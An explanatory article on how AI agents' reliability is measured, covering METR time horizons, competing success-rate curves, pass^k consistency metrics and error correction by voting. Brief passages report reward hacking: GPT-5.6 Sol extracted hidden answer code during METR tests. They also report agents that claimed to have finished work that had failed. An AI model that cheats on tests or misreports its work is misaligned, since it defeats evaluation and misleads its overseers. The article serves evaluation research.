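METR's January 2026 test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion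 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b log₂(T50/t)))

The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−b), which is 0.55 when b is 0.6. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

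T_p = T50 × 2^(−ln(p/(1−p))/b)

*tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted to the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of 0.56. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply 0.70. For each model, both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement.

The people METR hires and times have never seen the project before, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other agents and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them too narrowly from its own peers. If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, every horizon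 would shift by that factor and the doubling time wouldn't change, whereas an error that grew with task length would distort the doubling time too.

### Current horizons and doubling times

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
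| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | – |

The first five rows come from the table METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a fitting mistake that March. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

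When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that are easy for the agent and tasks that are too hard for it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the interval around its estimate extends to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

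Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at 50% success. That is roughly consistent with an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation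 80,000 Hours. Naam reports that Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index of model capability.

The models did worse on the update's more open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks whose answers a program can check.

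The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original suite | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original suite | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Original suite | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |
| Reported in November 2026 | Updated suite | about 3.6 months, or 110 days |

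Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period on both task suites. But changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which steepened the trend. Because the estimate is this sensitive to the choice of tasks, the latest figure of 110 days isn't good evidence that progress has slowed since January.

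The 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same pace as the 50% horizon, with doubling times of 213 and 212 days in the original paper. The 2025 models were thus better than earlier ones mainly because the whole curve of success rate against task length had stretched towards longer tasks, with little change in its shape.

### Three ways to get from 50% to 99%

Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed in May 2025 that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is the same however much it has already done. (A minute here is a minute of the time a person would need.) Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

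P(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T_p = T50 × ln(1/p) / ln 2

Ord's curve is the continuous-time version of the p^n rule for a chain of independent steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord thought long tasks might consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

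In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for parts that wear out or fail early. It adds a shape parameter, k:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

T_p = T50 × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/k)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. Each time the length already covered doubles, the hazard drops by 24% with k at 0.6 and by 35% with k at 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent therefore does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

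In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since an extra parameter always lets a curve fit at least as well. He also noticed that k had hardly changed over the years, while the horizons grew enormously. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have a lower k than other models, since its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average.

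The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated time horizon near 50% success, but a large effect at high success rates. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes.

If the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon is ln(1/0.99)/ln 2, or 0.0145, times the 50% horizon. For a 50% horizon of 960 minutes, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes.

Success at 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6. In METR's logistic model with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the 99% horizon is therefore 4.6 / 0.6, or about 7.7, doublings below the 50% horizon. That makes it about 200 times shorter, or just under 5 minutes.

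Under a Weibull distribution with k = 0.6, the ratio of 0.0145 is raised to the power 1/0.6. That gives 0.00086, so the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, b = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 76 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 second |

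On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts the lowest success rate of the three. The agent would complete 6% of 64-hour tasks under that model, 23% under the logistic and 20% under the Weibull.

In this example the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a sixth of the logistic's. Ord reports a much larger gap in Hamilton's fits, where the Weibull's is only a twentieth. Both can be right, because the ratio depends on the fitted parameters. If the curves share a 50% horizon, it is

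0.0145^(1/k) × 2^(4.6/b)

When k and b are both 0.6, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a sixth of the logistic's. Raising b to 0.78, or lowering k to 0.51 instead, reduces that to a twentieth. A Weibull with k = 0.71 agrees with the example's logistic at both 50% and 80% success, but its 99% horizon is about half the logistic's. Parameter values that are hard to distinguish using METR's data therefore give very different 99% horizons.

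The logistic fitted slightly better overall in Hamilton's comparison, but this didn't settle which curve is better. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he considers the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

#### What a nine costs on each curve

Once failures on tasks of a fixed length are rare, each further nine of reliability requires the 50% horizon to grow by a factor of 10 with a constant hazard, 14 with the logistic and 46 with the Weibull (3.3, 3.8 and 5.5 doublings). On each curve, every further nine takes the same number of doublings. If the horizon kept doubling at the pace reported in November and the curve kept its shape, nines would therefore arrive at regular intervals of between 12 and 20 months, depending on the curve.

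This resembles Karpathy's march of nines. But METR plots horizons against release dates, not against the computing, money or use behind each doubling, so, as with Tesla's record, the regular intervals don't show that every nine takes the same effort.

### Does the hazard fall or rise during a task?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that agents become less accurate as long runs go on. The study analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on four families of artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. In long runs, the average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This is the opposite of a falling hazard, which would favour giving agents long jobs because an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

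Success fell most steeply on the hidden chain. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links to follow, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B went from 100% at four links to 87% at eight and 13% at sixteen. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes eight links 87% of the time should complete sixteen about 76% of the time, so Qwen's hazard apparently rose sharply. DeepSeek-V3's results (67% at eight links and 27% at sixteen) are close to a constant hazard from the fourth link on, and GPT-4o-mini's (20% and 7%) look like a falling one. The differences could partly be luck, because all these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 runs.

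The drop from 0.58 to 0.44 is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it seems. A hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, but Mittal seems to have averaged accuracy over all long runs, including those that had already gone wrong. An agent that records a wrong balance at step 5 will probably report wrong balances from then on. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps and never recovers. Its average accuracy would still fall from 90% over the first ten steps to 60% over the last ten.

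Mittal also found that the first error usually came about a third of the way through. A constant hazard would produce that on average if 88% of the runs failed, so this doesn't show that the hazard rises either. When Mittal compared simple formulas for how success falls with task length, the constant-hazard formula fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The alternatives were a straight line and a sudden drop, and neither has a falling hazard.

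Mittal tested whether agents get worse during a task because the growing record of their own work confuses them. When the record was shortened but the number of steps stayed the same, success fell faster with task length. The agents may have needed the information that was removed.

#### How easy tasks hide a rising hazard

Hamilton's falling hazard and Mittal's rising one can both be correct because they measure different things. METR's data don't show when in a run an agent failed, only that agents fail more often on longer tasks, so the fitted hazard comes from comparing tasks of different lengths. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, that comparison can show a falling hazard even when the hazard rises during every run.

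For example, suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy. On both kinds, the agent becomes more likely to fail with each hour:

| Hour of the task | Chance of failing, hard tasks | Chance of failing, easy tasks | Chance of failing, all surviving runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 4% | 8.6% |

The combined hazard falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, and after three hours nearly all the surviving runs are on easy ones. If METR tested this agent on tasks of one, two, three and four hours, with the same mix at each length, it would measure success rates of 74.5%, 58.5%, 50% and 46%. A constant hazard starting from 74.5% would give 55.5%, 41% and 31% for the longer tasks. A constant hazard therefore doesn't fit these results, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent becomes steadier as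 it works.

Ord raised this possibility in his original essay, and METR's tasks appear to be mixed in this way. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on each of six runs of every such task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than the observed two-thirds.

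Mittal's own projections probably contain the same effect. The study gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is only 2%. The projection makes sense if Mittal calculated success separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results, since the most reliable combinations keep the average up. The projected success rate then falls slowly, from 30% at 30 steps to 24% at 100. The implied hazard falls sevenfold, from 2.2% per step between steps 8 and 15 to 0.3% between steps 30 and 100, even though the hazard for each combination is constant.

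If the same is true of METR's tasks, the Weibull's k of 0.6 reflects the variety of the tasks at least as much as the behaviour of the agents. A 99% horizon of 50 seconds would then be too pessimistic for someone who knows which tasks the agent handles well and gives it only those. Anyone who can't identify those tasks in advance would still face the failure rate of the full mix. To find out whether the hazard rises within runs, researchers would need to record the step at which each run first goes irreversibly wrong and compare runs on tasks of equal difficulty.

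### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR says it does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. A 50-second task gives a person time to do little more than read the instructions and type an answer. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices of method.

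An organisation could build enough tasks to tell the logistic and Weibull models apart. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, the logistic gives 99% success on tasks of just under five minutes, and the Weibull gives about 97%. Distinguishing them would take roughly 300 independent tasks of that length, which is more than METR's whole January suite, covering lengths from seconds to days. Running the same task many times wouldn't be a substitute, because an agent that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again.

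The scoring would have to be nearly perfect, however. If correct answers are marked wrong on one short task in a hundred, a flawless agent scores 99%, and with three such tasks, it scores 97%. The difference between the logistic and the Weibull would then be no larger than the error in the test. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, nearly a third in total, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. Such flaws have only a modest effect on a 50% horizon, because a few wrong scores among many failures barely move the curve, but at 99% the wrong scores can outnumber the agent's real failures. Undetected cheating causes the opposite error, because failures are scored as successes.

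METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown together. That is reasonable if new models improve at every kind of task at the same pace. But if 2% of tasks at every length contained some difficulty that no new model could handle, success rates could never exceed 98%, and no model would have a 99% horizon, however often the 50% horizon doubled.

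## Repeated runs of the same task: consistency tests and correction by voting

METR's time horizons depend on an agent's average success, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on a task it has already solved. Two agents could each succeed on half of their attempts, with one always solving the same half of the tasks and never the rest, and the other having an even chance on every attempt at any task. Someone who needs the same report every Monday can find out in a few trials whether the first agent can produce it, but the second would remain unreliable however many trials they ran.

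Researchers tell them apart using pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The first agent's pass^8 is still 50%, while the second's is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%.

Suppose one agent makes only systematic errors, which recur every time it attempts the task, and another makes only random errors, which may vanish on the next attempt. Retrying is an easy way to correct the second agent's errors, but the first agent needs a fix such as retraining.

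Most real agents make both kinds. If an agent's chance of success on a given task is p, then pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. For two attempts,

pass^2 = (average of p)² + (variance of p between tasks)

Both imagined agents have an average of 0.5, so the first term is 25% for each. The variance adds another 25 percentage points for the first agent and nothing for the second.

### Measuring pass^k

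*τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for jobs where a company needs the right outcome for every customer. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can identify the attempt that worked. The first imagined agent has a pass@8 of 50%, and the second has 99.6%.

Pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and gives its "pass@8" as 25%. That figure must be pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, because at least one success in eight attempts can't be less likely than success in one. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would be 1.9% rather than 25%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

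Suppose an agent succeeds on 15 of 20 attempts at a task. Raising 0.75 to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of 10%, but this method is too high on average, because a lucky run of successes inflates the eighth power more than an unlucky one deflates it. The formula in *τ-bench* counts all the ways of choosing eight attempts from the 20, and takes the share in which all eight succeeded:

C(15,8) / C(20,8) = 6,435 / 125,970 = 5.1%

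A small number of repeated runs provides little evidence about rare failures. If an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five, the 95% lower confidence bound on its true success rate is only 55%. After 20 successes out of 20, the bound is 86%. Tests of this size therefore can't confirm even 90% reliability (one nine) on an individual task.

### Four kinds of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems, and identifies four kinds that matter to all of them. It also proposes twelve measures for AI agents.

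| Dimension | Question | What the measures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence reveal when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
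| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Rule violations, severity |

The team first published the study in February 2026. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at every task in two benchmarks: GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve browsing the web and handling files, and the airline part of τ-bench. Where they could, the researchers set the models' temperature to zero; this setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. Outcomes still varied between runs, which the researchers attribute to causes such as rounding in the computers' arithmetic.

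Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. The first imagined agent scores 1. The second ought to score zero but would average 0.2, because five coin tosses often come out lopsided.

This score is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task has an underlying score of 0.64, and if its chance rises to 50%, the score falls to zero. That may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

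Prompt robustness is the success rate on reworded instructions divided by the success rate on the originals. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The score is capped at 1, so an agent unaffected by wording will tend to score slightly below 1 by chance.

The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

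1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks scores 0.67 if it always claims 90% confidence. If it always claims 60%, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.76, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which results to check. It would score 1 only if it claimed 100% on every success and 0% on every failure. An agent can be well calibrated without discrimination, which is the ability to tell successes from failures.

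The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare but severe harm.

#### Two years of small gains

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

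The overall score combines very different trends. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke rules less often, but outcome consistency remained low in every model. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, yet many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. The scores for broken tools and changed formats make up two-ninths of the overall score and had little room to rise, which flattens the overall trend somewhat.

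The τ-bench results come from only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because another group found errors in the other 24. An error in the answer key looks like a systematic error by the agent, and it makes a correct, confident agent appear overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved calibration but didn't reliably raise consistency. With 26 tasks, the standard error of an agent's average success rate can be nearly 10 percentage points, so a moderate improvement between two models is hard to detect.

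Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one agent program on each benchmark and used a language model to judge safety violations. Readers found a mistake in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency, and the revised version corrects it.

Reliability needs separate study as long as agents sometimes fail, because two agents with equal accuracy can then differ as much as the two imagined ones. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, which would make separate study unnecessary, but current agents are far from 100% success.

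### Newer models, twenty attempts each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, with 507 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The tasks come from retail, hotel and travel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records in a database. An attempt passes only if the final records are correct and the agent changed nothing else. A few tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message.

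The standard errors across tasks that Li and colleagues report are enough to calculate Rabanser's outcome consistency for their models. Outcome consistency equals 1 − 4(m(1−m) − v), where m is a model's average success and v is the variance of its success rate between tasks, which is 507 times the square of the standard error.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | Outcome consistency (calculated) |
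|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | – | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.86 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.49 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the imagined pair. Their average success rates differ by less than a percentage point, but Astra solved 47% of the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 18%. On the tasks that each model did not solve every time, Astra succeeded in about 21% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in about 48%. Most of Astra's errors are therefore systematic, while Kimi-K3 makes many more random ones.

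Qwen3.8-27B's results were even more like coin tosses. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time. On the 78% of tasks where its results varied, it succeeded in 52% of its attempts.

The calculated scores suggest that consistency can improve faster than Rabanser and colleagues found. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all score between 0.61 and 0.63, well below Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. But these scores come from one benchmark, and newer models aren't always more consistent, as Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B show. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also more consistent than GPT-5.4 but less successful, with an average seven points lower.

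A low pass^k alone doesn't show whether errors are systematic. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt at 18 tasks would have about a 61% chance of the same result, even if all its errors were random. The number of tasks an agent never solves is more informative. GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 54 of its attempts at one group of 18 tasks, which chance could explain only if its success rate there were very low.

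Repeated runs can also show what a change to an agent has broken. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, and uses McNemar's test to compare two versions of an agent by counting the tasks that changed status. Suppose that after an update, an agent starts consistently solving 30 tasks and stops consistently solving 12 others. The net gain of 18 hides the 12 regressions. If the update had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

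### A million steps without an error

Repetition can also correct random errors if several copies of a model attempt the same step and vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models that tried to write out a whole solution in one go did well up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

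Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for only one move per call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting arrangement, which the program passed to the next call, so no call had to keep track of a long history.

The program used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that got about 0.22% of moves wrong in trials. Alone, the model would make its first mistake after about 450 moves on average. For each move, the program therefore collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words), because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The error rate was around 0.1% for short replies but about 10% for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens.

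The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Meyerson and colleagues had estimated the cost at $3,500, or about a tenth of a cent for each of roughly 3.2 million votes. A stronger model, o3-mini, would have cost an estimated $9,400. GPT-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1-mini, but it got 36% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes, at a total cost of about $42,000.

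A short conventional program can solve the same puzzle almost instantly, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan without error. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, presents planning and generating ideas as the next step. In a first attempt at this, agents also voted on how to divide up multiplication problems. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

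### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. It contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, for some number j, so its probability is

p^(j+k) (1−p)^j

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer winning, and its probability is

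p^j (1−p)^(j+k)

The second is smaller than the first by a factor of (p/(1−p))^k, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1−p))^k to 1. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore

1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so when wrong decisions are rare, a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time. The last column adds a systematic error on one step in 10,000, where every copy gives the same wrong answer.

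| Lead required | Votes per step | Wrong decisions, random errors only | Success on a million steps, random errors only | Wrong decisions with systematic errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0% | 1 in 99 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,800 | 0% | 1 in 4,950 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

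Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more calls and raises the chance of finishing a million steps from 36% to 99%. Each additional vote of lead makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer, a gain of almost two nines. Each further nine of per-step reliability therefore takes about half a vote more per step, however many nines the system already has. A billion-step task would need a lead of only six for a 99.9% chance of success. By contrast, with a growth exponent of 0.5, each further nine requires a hundred times as much exposure.

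GPT-4.1-mini was right more often than the model in the table. At its measured error rate, the formula gives it a 0.6% chance of completing the puzzle with a lead of two and a 99% chance with a lead of three.

These low costs depend on the model already being good at each step. If it is right only 60% of the time, reducing wrong decisions to one in 100 million requires the winning answer to lead by 46 votes, which takes about 230 votes per step. If the model is right less than half the time and its wrong answers agree, voting makes the result worse.

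The steps also have to be small. If each reply covers 1,000 moves and each move is right 99% of the time, only about one reply in 23,000 is entirely correct. A vote would then almost never include two correct replies that match. By the formula in Meyerson and colleagues' paper, solving the puzzle this way would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per reply.

### When copies fail together

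The last column of the table shows the limit of voting. If one step in 10,000 has a systematic error, a million-step task contains about a hundred such steps, and the vote goes wrong on each of them. Requiring a three-vote lead instead of using a single vote still makes wrong decisions about a hundred times rarer, but further votes barely reduce them. The system could complete tasks of up to about 100 steps with 99% reliability.

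In the million-step run, move 10,241 came close to this, taking 18 votes to decide. With three competing answers and a required lead of three, between eight and ten of those votes must have been wrong, although the model's average error rate was far below 1%. Each peg's disks were listed with the top disk last, and the sample replies show that some copies of the model read the list from the wrong end. They concluded that disk 13 could go on top of disk 14, when the top disk on that peg was disk 2.

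The copies that made this mistake put disk 13 in one of two places in the new list, so the program counted their replies as two different answers. If they had all put it in the same place, the wrong answer would have had a nearly even chance of winning the vote. When Meyerson and colleagues collected more replies after the decision, the right answer's lead kept growing.

They also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors should have produced no more than one or two such moves in the whole run. The number was much higher when they accepted long replies as votes and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these replies reduced shared errors but affected the average error rate much less.

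In an earlier trial, two runs over the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common. Meyerson and colleagues took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently independent, but each run would have contained only about 22 errors. By the rule of three, the trial could not rule out that up to 14% of them were systematic.

Systematic errors are probably much more common in less uniform work. On the tasks GPT-6 Astra didn't solve every time in Li and colleagues' test, about four in five attempts failed, so most votes would usually go to failed attempts. As companies remove random errors from their models, voting has fewer errors to correct. The remaining systematic errors have to be fixed through the slower cycle of use, failure and repair.

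Some systematic errors can be turned into random ones. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, adding irrelevant variation to it, or using different models, although they didn't test these methods in the million-step run. Rabanser and colleagues found sensitivity to wording, which gives some reason to think rewording would help. If a model fails only on certain phrasings of a request, voting will fail every time when all copies receive one of those phrasings, but may succeed when the copies receive many different ones.

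### What an independent check adds

A check that works differently from the model can catch an error that all the copies share. The wrong replies at move 10,241 put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which the rules forbid. A few lines of code that test whether a move is legal would have rejected all of them without a vote.

Suppose a model makes a systematic error on one step in 10,000, and an independent check misses a tenth of these errors. The rate of undetected errors falls to one in 100,000, which adds one nine of reliability. Now suppose the checker is another copy of the same model, which misses 80% of the errors because it has the same blind spots, and misses a tenth of the rest. It misses 82% in total, so the rate of undetected errors falls only to about one in 12,000.

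It is hard to know in advance how many errors a checker shares with the model. Measuring this requires collecting the model's real errors, which gets harder as the model improves. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with separately written programs.

A good check also makes retries useful. In Li and colleagues' test, a perfect check that picked out a successful attempt would raise Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 52% to 89% over 20 attempts. Even a check that wrongly rejects some good attempts may do little harm, since each false alarm only leads to another attempt.

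Retries are harder outside a test. Li and colleagues restored the database before every attempt, but a company that has paid a refund may not be able to get it back. So the agent's actions have to be checked before they take effect, for instance by letting the agent work on a copy of the records.

The check must also examine the records themselves. Many failed attempts in the test ended normally after the agent had made valid changes, so the failure was not visible in its messages or individual tool calls. On average, about 80% of failures occurred because agents mishandled tool errors, unmet conditions or unsuccessful searches, and some agents carried on as though the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that it had finished.

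Li and colleagues could detect all of this because they had specified the correct outcome of every task in advance. A company giving an agent new work usually can't specify the outcomes, because working them out is the agent's job. The company can still enforce rules that apply to every case, such as never refunding more than the customer paid, but an agent can obey all of them and still refund the wrong order.

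## Agents at work: what deployment records show

When an agent does real work, usually nobody has specified the correct result in advance. Deployment records therefore count how often a person objected, stepped in or later undid the work, much as California's disengagement reports counted takeovers by safety drivers.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides the record most like miles per disengagement. A Stanford team collects programming sessions from developers who agreed to log them publicly. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response. In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. At about nine tool calls per turn, the agents averaged roughly 190 tool calls between interruptions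 and 17 between objections of any kind, including interruptions.

These averages are based on a known amount of use, and the researchers don't sell agents. But the volunteers are early adopters, about 69% of the data comes from one agent (Anthropic's Claude Code), and the researchers used a language model to identify which messages were objections.

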